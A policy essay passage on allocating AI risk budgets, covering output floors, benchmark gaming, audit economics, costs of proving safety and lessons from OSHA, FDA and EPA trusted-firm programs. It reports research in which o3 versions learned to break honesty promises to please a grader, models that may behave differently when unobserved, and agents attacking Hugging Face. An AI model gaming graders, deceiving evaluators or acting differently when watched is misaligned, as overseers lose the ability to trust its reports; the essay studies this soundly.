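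A risk regulator could use the same formula. Suppose it assigns 2.0 points per unit to any system of A's type and sets the floor at 72.5% of that, or 1.45. A's own evidence supports 1.0, but A would have to use 1.45, so its 40 points would allow about 28 units instead of 40. If A's evidence was wrong and its real intensity was 2.0, the floor would reduce its real risk from 80 points to 55. If the evidence was right, the floor would unnecessarily prevent about 12 units of safe activity.

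A developer at the floor also earns nothing by becoming even safer. And somebody has to work out the standard figure. Bank regulators had decades of loan losses to draw on, but an AI regulator would have to start with rough categories based on facts such as computing power, the number of users and whether people can download the model.

### How AI developers can raise a score

AI companies already compete on public rankings, and some have found ways to improve their position without improving their models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

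If a developer tests 27 equally good versions and their results differ only by noise, the best result will on average be about two standard deviations better than the true value. Suppose developer B's real intensity is 1.5 and the test has a standard deviation of 0.2. By reporting only the best of 27 results, B could appear to have an intensity of 1.1. Its 30 points would then allow 27 units instead of 20, and its real risk would be 41 points.

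A different problem arises when a safety test mostly measures general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared the general capability scores of a large set of models with their results on safety benchmarks. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models reliably did better, so a company could present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety. Desai and colleagues' findings on a social-bias test suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

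If safety scores rise with capability, a developer might earn a larger risk budget by building a more powerful model, even though the extra power made the model more dangerous. The regulator could reward only the part of a safety score that capability does not predict. But this would sometimes be unfair, because a model that understands medicine better may really give less dangerous health advice.

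Training can also teach the model itself to aim for the score. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developer intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's actions which it has learned.

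*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

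| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, although the strength of the trend varied. In a separate experiment, training an open OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

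These results show that a model can learn to please a grader without anyone at OpenAI intending it, much as the German banks' models became too optimistic without obvious fraud. A regulator whose test resembled the developer's training could give a high score to a model that would behave differently when it believed nobody was grading it. The results do not show how OpenAI's released models behave, because those also receive safety training.

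A regulator could use the same method as a check, but it would need permission to retrain copies of the developer's model. Telling a model what the grader wants is less reliable. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the user and the grader as a test and sided with the user.

### What each defence costs

Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training on them in advance. But if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may see every question during the first test. The regulator would need new questions each time, plus a few old ones to check that the new test was no harder. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding faults in the test, and a developer that loses points will want to see the questions its model got wrong. The regulator could publish each set after using it. Even new questions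 would not detect a model that had learned what graders generally like.

Registering tests in advance addresses selective reporting. The developer would name the version, the tests and the number of attempts before starting, then report every result. It could still run private tests first and choose the version that scored best, but the regulator could remove most of the benefit by running one official test on that version. Luck in the private tests would not carry over, so B's best version out of 27 would, on average, score its real intensity of 1.5. However, registration adds paperwork and delay, and engineers run so many informal tests that the regulator would have to define which ones must be registered.

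Audits can find results that a company has left out. They deter a company only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from hiding the result

Suppose points cost $100,000 each and B could gain ten, worth $1 million, by hiding a bad result. If auditors examine one developer in five each year and find half of what it has hidden, the chance of detection is 10%, and the penalty must exceed $10 million to deter B. Taking away B's 30 points would not be enough if B could buy replacements for $3 million. The regulator would need large fines, a ban on buying points or more frequent audits. With so few developers, it could audit all of them every year and choose at random which records to examine.

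Experience with banks suggests that audits help but are not enough. Arnal and Lannoo report that the European Central Bank's review of banks' models from 2016 to 2021 produced more than 5,000 findings. The review raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or roughly 12% for the models reviewed. Substantial differences between the banks' models remained, which is one reason to have a floor as well.

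A regulator can also remove the incentive to omit results by treating any missing result as the worst plausible one. This works only for tests on a required list, because a developer that never looks for a problem has no result to leave out. The rule would also hurt a small company that ran out of money for testing. If the penalty for failures is too high, staff may stop recording them, which is a familiar problem with workplace injury rates. Developers that promptly report their own failures should therefore face a smaller penalty than those that auditors catch, though they may still have to lose points if the failure shows they pose a higher risk.

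Finally, the regulator can limit how much any one test lowers a developer's assessed intensity, for example to 10%. This would reduce the gain from cheating on one test, but it would also reduce the reward for a real breakthrough against one danger, so developers would have less reason to pay for the research. The limit would also fail if the tests shared a weakness. A model that had learned to please graders could do well on all of them, and five tests would together lower the assessed intensity by up to 41%. An output floor would still limit the total reduction, provided the standard figure came from facts the model could not influence, such as its training compute and number of users.

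## The cost of proof and the advantage of large developers

Registered tests, fresh questions and yearly audits all cost money, and much of that cost is the same however much a developer does afterwards. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes the same experts and the same number of attempts whether the model will serve a thousand customers or a hundred million. Any company needs about 1,000 attacks without a success to show that a safeguard fails less than 0.3% of the time. A large developer can spread these fixed costs over more activity, so it pays less per unit than a small rival that is equally safe.

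### When proof pays

Suppose the regulator assigns a risk intensity of 4.0 points per unit to every developer that has not proved its safety. Proof costs $12 million and lasts a year, and a risk point is worth $1 million a year. Under the performance-weighted rule, an unproven A would have a ratio of 40 ÷ 4.0, or 10. The other developers' ratios are 20, 8 and 2.5, so A would get 10 ÷ 40.5 of the budget, or 24.7 points. Proving its true intensity of 1.0 raises A's allowance to 56.7 points, and the extra 32 points are worth $32 million.

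Suppose that D is actually as safe as A. Proving it would raise D's allowance from 3.5 points to 12.8. The extra 9.3 points are worth $2.7 million less than the proof costs, so D is better off not proving it, and the regulator keeps treating D as four times as dangerous as it is.

| Developer | True intensity | Points without proof | Points with proof | Gain after paying for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
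| A | 1.0 | 24.7 | 56.7 | $20.0 million |
| B | 1.5 | 12.9 | 28.4 | $3.4 million |
| C | 2.5 | 7.4 | 11.3 | −$8.1 million |
| D, if as safe as A | 1.0 | 3.5 | 12.8 | −$2.7 million |

Each row changes one developer's rating and leaves the others unchanged. C loses partly because it has less safety to prove, but D's only disadvantage is its size. A developer as safe as A would need about 14 units of activity to break even.

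The table counts only the value of the points, but proof also lets D use one point per unit of activity instead of four. If D could not trade points, proof would let it run 12.8 units instead of 0.9, which would be worth the cost if each unit earned slightly more than $1 million. Proof would also be worth the cost if it lasted two years, but evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. That is prudent, but a developer may then have to pay for proof again after every major change to its models.

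### What checking costs now

Emissions trading has produced the best measurements of how these costs vary with size. In *Assessment of Costs to UK Participants of Compliance with Phase III*, Talbot (2016) surveyed British companies about the administrative costs of the EU ETS, excluding the price of allowances. Plants that emitted more than 500,000 tonnes a year typically spent £0.03 per tonne. Those in the main scheme that emitted less than 25,000 tonnes typically spent £2.83 per tonne, more than 90 times as much. Very small sources accounted for half the cost of monitoring and reporting but less than 2% of emissions.

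Irish firms had a similar experience in the system's pilot phase, from 2005 to 2007. *Assessing the transaction costs of firms in the EU ETS* found average costs of €0.05 per tonne for the largest firms and €2.02 for small ones, over 18% of the allowance price. An overall average can hide this burden on small firms. *The (Ir)relevance of Transaction Costs in Climate Policy Instrument Choice* (2014) put the transaction costs of various German climate policies, for government and companies together, at 6 to 18 euro cents per tonne in 2011, less than 2% of the allowance price.

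Testing AI agents has become expensive enough to exclude some outside researchers. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once. Running everything eight times to check whether the agents behave consistently would cost about $320,000. Researchers can shrink some fixed-question benchmarks by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they have shrunk agent benchmarks, which involve long tasks, by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

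Investigating an incident can cost more than running benchmarks. The Next Web reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) that METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages between about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that its output was deceptive. A small developer could not easily give its investigators that much computing power.

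The estimated costs of complying with AI laws are lower than many companies' complaints suggest. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that evaluations, documentation and quality management under a strict draft of the Act would cost about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations and €1.4 million for one trained with a hundred times as many. That is 1.34% of the investment in the first model and 0.07% of the investment in the second. The Future Society considered even the higher share negligible. However, the draft differed from the final law, and the estimate left out safety testing that companies already did.

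Complying with New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose how they manage safety, might take a company 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, according to the think tank AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. Language models produced that estimate, and New York has since amended the law. For a Californian rule on risk assessments, AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* compared an official estimate of 120 hours in the first year with estimates of 400 to 580 hours from two language models, and warned that all such estimates are unreliable.

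These costs are far below the $12 million in the example. If D could prove its safety for €1.4 million, it would do so. But that money pays for documents and a limited set of tests, which could not measure catastrophic risk accurately enough to divide a budget. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that would detect deliberate deception by the developer. The cost rises with each level, and the top two are not yet feasible. An earned allowance gives developers more reason to deceive auditors, so a regulator would eventually want the top levels, whose costs are unknown.

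### What happened in other industries

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers one test of whether compliance costs help large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, suggest two ways this could happen. Larger firms have more resources for compliance, and business customers may prefer larger suppliers because their products are better. The published version tracked the companies that supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

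The overall effects had disappeared by the end of the year, but they lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. An earned risk allowance would keep AI developers under constant close examination, so the advertising result may be the better guide. Still, the study measured which suppliers websites chose, so it cannot show how much of the change came from small suppliers' compliance costs.

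Regulation can also protect established companies by discouraging new ones. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied American cement makers after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. The amendments significantly raised the sunk cost of entry, the money a new company cannot recover if it leaves. Ryan estimated that this increase cost producers and consumers a combined $810 million to $3.2 billion. An analysis that left out changes in the market over time did not show the harm to consumers and gave the opposite effect on existing companies, presumably because it included their new costs but not their protection from new rivals.

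Neither law rewarded companies for proving that they were safer than the rest. Banking rules came closer to doing so, and the largest banks gained most because few others could afford their own risk models.

### The case for an expensive test

A regulator might accept some disadvantage for small developers if large ones create most of the risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York first defined large developers by computing power, then switched to revenue when it amended its law.

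Revenue is a rough guide to danger, though. Brundage and colleagues give Safe Superintelligence as an example of an advanced developer that does not prioritize releasing products. Such a company could build a dangerous model while earning very little. In the running example, the original D is a quarter of A's size but creates just as much risk.

Scale may also improve safety itself. A large company can employ specialists in biology and computer security, and it sees more incidents to learn from. But Meta and xAI, which also have plenty of money, did badly in the Future of Life Institute's index.

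Proof may also save a developer money, offsetting part of its cost. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that good safety records reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure. In research it cites from the nuclear industry, judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company is run could reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. If D saved $3 million a year this way, proof would be worth its cost. However, nuclear operators work under decades of established law and insurance practice, and insurers have begun trying to exclude AI from ordinary policies.

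The most interesting argument is that a costly test can separate serious developers from careless ones. Economists call this signalling. A developer that knows its model is dangerous expects to fail and does not want to waste $12 million, so a willingness to pay for the test is itself some evidence of safety. A developer applies if:

chance of passing × value of proof > cost of the test

A poor test can attract a large dangerous developer while deterring a small safe one. Suppose a dangerous company of A's size has a 20% chance of passing as if its intensity were 1.0. Its expected gain is $6.4 million, so it does not apply. If the test is poor and the chance is 50%, the expected gain rises to $16 million and the company applies. A safe company of D's size with a 90% chance of passing expects to gain only $8.3 million, so it does not apply.

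Signalling therefore works only if danger lowers a developer's chance of passing, or raises its cost, by enough to outweigh differences in size. It also fails if a safe company cannot borrow the money, or if a careless one has investors who will pay for any number of attempts. If the dangerous company in the example passes with a true intensity of 4.0, its 56.7 points will allow it to create 227 points of real risk.

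### Making proof affordable

The simplest remedy is for the government to pay for testing. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed commission to oversee AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties would generally cover. In Europe, the consultancy Intellera (2022) recommended publicly supported innovation hubs and testing facilities to cut small firms' costs under the AI Act, but acknowledged that the law's effect on these firms still needed a dedicated study.

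Free tests would remove the signal, because even a developer that expected to fail would have nothing to lose by applying. The regulator could instead charge only developers that fail. D, with its 90% chance of passing, would then expect a net gain of $7.1 million. But large, dangerous developers would also be more willing to apply. A company of A's size would apply with a 27% chance of passing, where before it would have needed 37%.

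A public subsidy for proof may also add less activity than it seems to. If the government paid for D's proof, the total activity that the budget allows would rise only from 81.1 units to 85.3, because most of D's new points would come from A, which uses them equally well. At $1 million a unit, the public would spend $12 million to gain $4.2 million of extra activity. A subsidy would need other benefits to justify it, such as lower prices or a safety method that A had not tried.

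Sharing evidence would reduce the total cost of proof. According to Hugging Face's article, developers, academics and auditors pay separately for overlapping tests and rarely publish results in enough detail for others to reuse. Suppose half of D's $12 million would go on testing a safety filter that two other small developers also use. If the three split the cost of those tests equally, D would pay $8 million in total, and proof would be worth paying for.

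But each developer would prefer to wait for another to pay first, unless later users had to reimburse part of the cost. A would also have less reason to produce evidence that helped its rivals. A filter that works in one system may fail in another, since agents' test results depend heavily on the software around the model. The regulator could accept shared evidence about the filter, but D would still have to test its whole system. If many developers used the same filter, one undiscovered flaw could affect them all.

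The regulator could also accept weaker evidence from a developer when a mistake about its intensity would do less harm. If the regulator gave D an intensity of 1.0 when the true value was 4.0, D could create 38 unrecorded points. The same error about A would allow 170. However, five developers like D could together create as much unrecorded risk as one A.

Britain applied lighter scrutiny to small plants by letting those emitting less than 25,000 tonnes leave the main ETS and skip mandatory verification. Talbot found that small plants that stayed paid £2.83 per tonne, while those that left paid £2.19, still about 70 times the cost at the largest plants. According to the European Commission, the EU is also extending some of the AI Act's relief for small companies, such as simpler technical documentation, to somewhat larger ones. Any size limit gives companies a reason to stay just below it.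 Lighter scrutiny also weakens the reward for thorough proof if a company can earn the same allowance with less.

A provisional allowance would let a new company start work while it gathered evidence. Suppose the regulator treated D as having an intensity of 2.0 for its first year. D would get 6.8 points and could run 3.4 units instead of 0.9. But full proof would then add only 6.0 points instead of 9.3, so D would have less reason to pay for it. If D's true intensity were 4.0, it would create 13.7 points of real risk, about four times as much as without the provisional allowance. The allowance would have to expire on a fixed date, and the regulator would have to stop companies from starting new subsidiaries to get another one.

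Size-based fees deal more directly with the fixed cost. If A and D shared the $24 million cost of their two proofs in proportion to activity, A would pay $19.2 million and D $4.8 million. With D proven too, A's proof would raise its allowance from 20.8 points to 51.3, still leaving it about $11 million better off after the fee. D would gain about $4.5 million. A could fairly complain that it was subsidising a competitor, and its reward for proof would fall by more than a third. In return, the regulator would learn whether D was safe, which it cannot learn if D never applies. Combined with a charge for failing, size-based fees look like the best of these remedies, provided the test is good enough to catch most dangerous developers.

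### When large developers write the tests

An established developer can gain from an expensive test even if the test reveals nothing. Suppose proof costs $8 million, so D gets tested and A's allowance is 51.3 points. If A persuades the regulator to add $4 million of unnecessary tests, D drops out and A's allowance returns to 56.7 points. A pays $4 million more but gains points worth about $5.5 million.

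Large developers already help shape the standards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, has published a report on how outsiders should assess advanced models, based on its members' own practices. These companies know more than anyone about testing such models, and leaving them out would probably produce worse tests. But methods that suit a company with thousands of staff may be impractical for one with fifty. A requirement to monitor every conversation would also exclude developers who publish their models for download, even if they had another way to control the risk.

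Paying the auditor gives large developers a further advantage. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that auditors may review big clients too favourably in order to keep them. Auditors also have a reputation to protect, but a small audit firm that depends on one developer for most of its income would find it hard to report a bad result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and developers to use standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient reviewer. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

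In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI verification. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations and sets requirements for their expertise and methods, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reported. Neither law divides a risk budget, so legislators did not have to decide how much a small company should pay for proof. A regulator dividing such a budget could publish the cost of each required test. It could also drop any test whose results had never changed a developer's rating, unless the test guarded against a danger too rare to have appeared yet.

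## What programs for trusted firms have shown

A regulator could also reduce the cost of proof by asking developers with a good record for less of it. American agencies have tried this with medical software, workplace safety and pollution. None of their programs gave members a larger share of a budget, but they show how much checking a good record can replace.

### Appraising the company instead of the product

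The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. Part of the paperwork for a new product describes how the company writes and tests its code, a process that may hardly differ between products. In July 2017 the FDA began a "precertification" pilot to find out whether it could appraise a company once, then review each of its products more quickly and track how they performed in use.

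Nine companies took part. Under federal law, the FDA would have needed approval from the White House budget office to collect identical information from ten or more. According to the FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), appraisers met each company's specialists in areas such as software, security and clinical work. They gathered 250 indicators and metrics of good practice, in categories such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawing a faulty update). The FDA learned more from such data than from companies' written procedures. Some companies could show only that they followed their procedures, while the most mature could point to a case where an indicator had led them to improve a product.

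The FDA tested the idea in two ways. Its staff re-reviewed old applications, replacing some of the software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Brief summaries worked worst because they raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. The FDA concluded that reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company had passed, which they would accept without re-examining it, or a detailed report. For some new applications, staff also prepared a mock review based on the appraisal and compared it with the ordinary review, which still decided whether the product could go on sale.

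An appraisal could cover a company's development methods for several products at once. But the FDA found that an appraisal could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. These reviews were especially valuable for riskier or novel devices. The FDA also could not yet identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

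The law also limited the pilot. The FDA could not require companies to give it extra information. It could formally try the approach only on new types of device, and any special conditions it set for one device would have applied to all later equivalent devices, including those from companies that nobody had appraised. In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and said a new approach would need legislation.

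The pilot included too few devices to show whether trusted companies make safer products. The early appraisals also had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support decisions. The pilot did show which questions reviewers could not answer by looking at the company alone.

An AI regulator could similarly appraise a developer's security and incident reporting once, but it would still have to test each model and check that its safeguards were on. Anthropic's first place in the Future of Life Institute's index, for example, did not prevent the lapse in its biology filters.

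Suppose the $12 million cost of proof in the earlier example consists of $5 million for examining the company and $7 million for testing one model. A developer that released three models a year would pay $36 million for three full examinations. If the regulator examined the company only once, the cost would fall by 28%, to $26 million. A good record would not reduce that remaining cost.

### Exempting exemplary workplaces from inspection

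The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. Worksites that qualify are exempt from routine inspections. OSHA still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a complaint, and it re-evaluates sites at the top level, called Star, every three to five years.

The entry tests are demanding on paper. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) that a site had to have run a full safety-management system for at least a year, and have no open enforcement case and no wilful violation in the previous three years. Three to five OSHA staff then spent about four days checking injury records, interviewing employees and walking through the site. Volunteers from companies already in the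 program did some of this work.

A site also needs a low injury rate:

injury rate = recordable injuries and illnesses ÷ hours worked × 200,000

A rate of 2.4 means 2.4 cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what a hundred full-time employees work in a year. The site's three-year rate must be below its industry's average for one of the three most recent years, and the site may choose the most favourable. This is a low standard for a program that promises to recognise exemplary workplaces, so OSHA depends heavily on its visits to distinguish them from workplaces that are only better than average.

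The program grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, partly because OSHA's head office gave its regions yearly targets for new members. The regional officials under pressure to expand the program also decided whether to recommend removing a site after a death.

As the program grew, it created work for OSHA as well as saving it. OSHA directly managed 1,543 of the sites in 2008, and re-evaluating each one every three to five years would take roughly 300 to 500 visits a year. Several regional administrators told the GAO that further expansion would be difficult with their existing resources. The GAO warned that the program was drawing staff away from inspecting other workplaces, which may have needed it more.

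### What the auditors found

Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 people died at 30 of the program's sites. The GAO found no evidence in the program files that regional staff had reassessed those sites or considered removing them. It had to reconstruct what had happened from interviews and inspection records.

In *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General reported that OSHA had cited 79 sites in the program for serious violations between October 2008 and September 2012, after deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals.

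| What happened next | 30 sites with deaths | 79 sites with serious violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the program as before | 17 | 55 |
| Went on conditional status | 5 | 2 |
| Withdrew or faced removal | 5 | 22 |
| Still under investigation | 3 | – |

One of the 17 sites that stayed in the program had three fatal accidents in the period. Another was cited for ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious, and kept its Star rating. A single death does not prove that a site is badly run, and the regions may have been right to keep some of these sites. But OSHA's head office could not tell whether they were right, because the regions did not have to record their reasons.

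The inspector general also counted 157 sites with injury rates above their industry's average for at least two years. Together with the 79 that OSHA had cited, they made up 13% of the program, and most were still in it. OSHA's rules caused much of the delay. Staff did not have to act until a site's rate over three years, or in some cases four, was too high, and the site then had two more years to improve. A site could therefore stay in the program for up to six years with a worse record than its industry's average.

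Under a risk budget, a similar delay would let unapproved risk accumulate. If developer A became twice as dangerous as its assessment showed, it would create 40 extra points of risk a year. Over six years that would come to 240 points, or about a 1-in-4,200 chance of catastrophe.

The injury figures were unreliable. At 35% of the sites for which the GAO could compare data, the reported rates differed from those OSHA found on its visits. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true rate was 1.7. In almost 80% of cases, OSHA's regional offices had not obtained the approval they needed to check the rates against medical records. The inspector general later compared two sets of figures for 63 evaluations, which it had not chosen at random, and found that the figures differed by more than half in 38 of them.

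Some employees told the GAO that managers used the program's injury targets to pressure workers not to report injuries, which would likely make the reported injury counts too low.

### OSHA's defence

In its *Response to OIG's Draft Audit Report No. 02-13-203-10-105* (2013), OSHA accepted that the program had deficiencies but called the auditors' use of the 13% figure misleading. It argued that an above-average injury rate did not prove that a site was failing to protect its workers. Injury rates describe the past, they fluctuate, and OSHA considers many other things when it evaluates a site.

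The arithmetic supports OSHA's point that injury rates fluctuate. At a site with 50 full-time workers, one injury in a year gives a rate of 2.0 and two give a rate of 4.0. If the industry's average is 2.4, the second injury moves the site from better than average to much worse. Chance can also make a site look safer than it is. A site of this size that was exactly as dangerous as its industry would average 1.2 injuries a year, but would still have about a 30% chance of recording none in a given year.

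Averaging over several years is therefore sensible, but it does not justify waiting for a bad average before taking a closer look. OSHA could have visited a site after one poor year without removing it from the program. The inspector general also criticised OSHA for not asking why its evaluations had missed problems at sites where people later died or complained.

In May 2013, OSHA began putting a site's membership on hold after a death there until it had finished its inspection. In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information* (2017), the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General examined the 23 members that had reported a death or catastrophe since July 2013. It found that OSHA had followed up properly on every one, an improvement on the 30 cases with nothing on file.

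The remaining weakness was in tracking accidents among contractors' employees. If a contractor's employee died, the contractor had to tell OSHA, but it might not mention that the accident happened at a member's site, and OSHA often could not make the connection itself. One member reported more than two million hours of work by 1,478 contract workers but did not name any of their employers. When OSHA asked, the member listed 97 contractors. An AI regulator could lose track of incidents in the same way if a trusted developer's models ran on other companies' computers or in their products.

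According to OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates*, injury rates at 1,006 non-construction sites averaged 53% below those of their industries. For injuries serious enough to keep people off work or change their duties, rates averaged 59% lower. The sites had more than 308,000 employees, so luck at a few small workplaces could not explain the gap.

The comparison does not show that the program makes workplaces safer. Sites need below-average injury rates to join, so members would have lower rates than their industries even if joining changed nothing. The GAO pointed out in 2009 that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the program. A study OSHA commissioned from Gallup did not settle the question, because only 34% of members completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their figures. The 2024 results suggest that OSHA is exempting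 workplaces that are safer than most, provided the sites reported their injuries honestly.

### Longer gaps for the longest-serving members

In June 2026, OSHA extended the idea by adding a "VPP Elite" status. Under its *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), a site can qualify after at least 15 consecutive years in the program. OSHA then re-evaluates it every seven to eight years instead of every three to five, partly to free staff to bring in more employers.

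The conditions are stricter than those for Star. In each of the previous five years, the site must have had below-average injury rates, no work-related employee deaths and no serious citations. It must also send OSHA a more detailed self-evaluation each year. If it fails any condition, it returns to the ordinary schedule within 30 days and needs five clean years to regain Elite status.

This is better than the old six-year delay because one bad year is enough to end the privilege. But it relies on the site's own injury figures, and auditors have twice found such figures unreliable. OSHA plans to review the new tier after five years, when many Elite sites may not yet have had a visit on the longer schedule. The manual lists low take-up as a reason to end the tier but does not mention worse injury rates.

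OSHA made the opposite choice for its longest-standing members. A site with at least 25 years at Star level can become "VPP Emeritus", which brings a letter of commendation and the right to buy a brass plate. The site then leaves the program, stops sending self-evaluations and goes back on the list for routine inspections. An AI regulator could likewise separate recognition from exemption, since praising a developer's record is much less risky for the public than inspecting the developer less often.

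### Companies that like to be seen

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regarded Performance Track, which ran from 2000 to 2009, as its flagship voluntary program. Members had to comply substantially with environmental law and make progress towards further goals they set themselves. In return, the EPA praised them publicly, gave them low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some rules. For example, some members could report less often or store hazardous waste for longer.

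The EPA claimed that Performance Track rewarded the nation's top environmental performers. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, tested that claim with research that the EPA partly funded. They examined how the agency screened applicants, compared members with similar facilities that had not joined, and surveyed both groups. They found no evidence for the EPA's sweeping claims and could not show that members were top performers. Members stood out most for their readiness to engage with government and community groups, and Coglianese and Nash call them "extroverts" rather than leaders.

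This means that the EPA gave members privileges without evidence that distinguished them from nonmembers, though it does not prove that members were ordinary polluters. A voluntary program attracts companies that value recognition, and those companies may or may not be the cleanest.

AI regulators could easily repeat this mistake. A developer that publishes long safety reports and attends every summit will look more responsible than a quiet one, especially in an index that gives credit for disclosure, as the Future of Life Institute's does. Openness is valuable because it lets outsiders check a company's claims. A regulator should reward openness by accepting the evidence it produces, but it shouldn't treat openness itself as proof of low risk.

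Performance Track also stayed small. About 783 facilities joined over its lifetime, and 547 were members when it ended. Five organisations, including Johnson & Johnson and the US Postal Service, ran 142 of those 547. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox", in which programs with larger rewards tend to have fewer participants. This is probably because an agency offering valuable privileges has to ask more of applicants, so fewer apply. An AI regulator would have less trouble filling places, because there are few developers and permission to do more is valuable to each of them. But it would face more pressure to admit companies that had not earned a place.

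### Rules for giving and withdrawing trust

Admission should depend on results that an outsider can check. The regulator should publish its criteria before the first appraisal and compare applicants with developers that did not apply. No official should both have a target for recruiting members and vote on removing existing ones. As the FDA found, approving a company should shorten the review of its next product only where the company's appraisal already covered what the product review would check.

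Once a developer is in, the regulator has to decide how often to look again. Frequent reviews cost money, while long gaps let problems continue. If a full review costs *c*, a developer deteriorates with probability *λ* per year, and the undetected damage then costs *h* a year, the yearly cost of reviewing every *T* years is approximately:

yearly cost = c ÷ T + λhT ÷ 2

The second term contains a half because a problem that starts at a random moment lasts, on average, for half the gap between reviews. The cost is lowest when:

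T = √(2c ÷ λh)

Suppose a review of A costs $12 million, A has a 10% chance each year of becoming twice as dangerous, and the regulator values each of the 40 extra risk points at $1 million. The best gap between reviews is about two and a half years. If a long, clean record showed that the chance was only 2.5%, the gap could double to about five years.

A developer must therefore be a quarter as likely to deteriorate before it deserves half as many reviews. By the same formula, OSHA's move from a typical gap of four years between reviews to seven and a half makes sense if other Star sites are about three and a half times as likely to deteriorate as Elite sites. OSHA's manual contains no such estimate. Deterioration is probably much more likely for an AI developer than for a factory, because each new model can bring new dangers, however good the developer's record.

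Between full reviews, the regulator needs information that the developer cannot filter. It could make unannounced visits, read a random sample of incident logs and let employees report concerns directly. To save time, OSHA once let two regions check only one or two of the four parts of a site's safety system. It ended the practice because the parts depended on one another and the short reviews missed key aspects. A short AI review should therefore cover everything briefly and focus on what has changed, as OSHA now does for some renewals.

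A serious incident should automatically trigger a review. OSHA's 2013 rule worked because it gave regional officials less discretion. The 2026 manual allows 30 days to mark a site inactive after an employee's death, up from ten under the 2013 rule. The immediate steps mostly affect recognition. OSHA asks the site to take down its program flag and changes its status online, while the accident itself leads to an inspection. The site returns to the routine inspection list only if it withdraws or OSHA removes it from the program.

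An AI regulator should restore full scrutiny first. In the running example, the performance weight raises A's allowance from 40 points to 56.7. After a serious incident, the regulator could freeze the extra 16.7 points and resume ordinary inspections the same day. A would still have enough for its current 40 units of activity, unless the incident showed that its risk intensity was above 1.0. At $1 million a point, a six-month freeze would cost A about $8 million. That is enough to tempt a company to hide an incident, so the penalty for hiding one has to be greater than the loss from reporting it. Under OSHA's manual, failing to report a death or severe injury can itself be grounds for removal.

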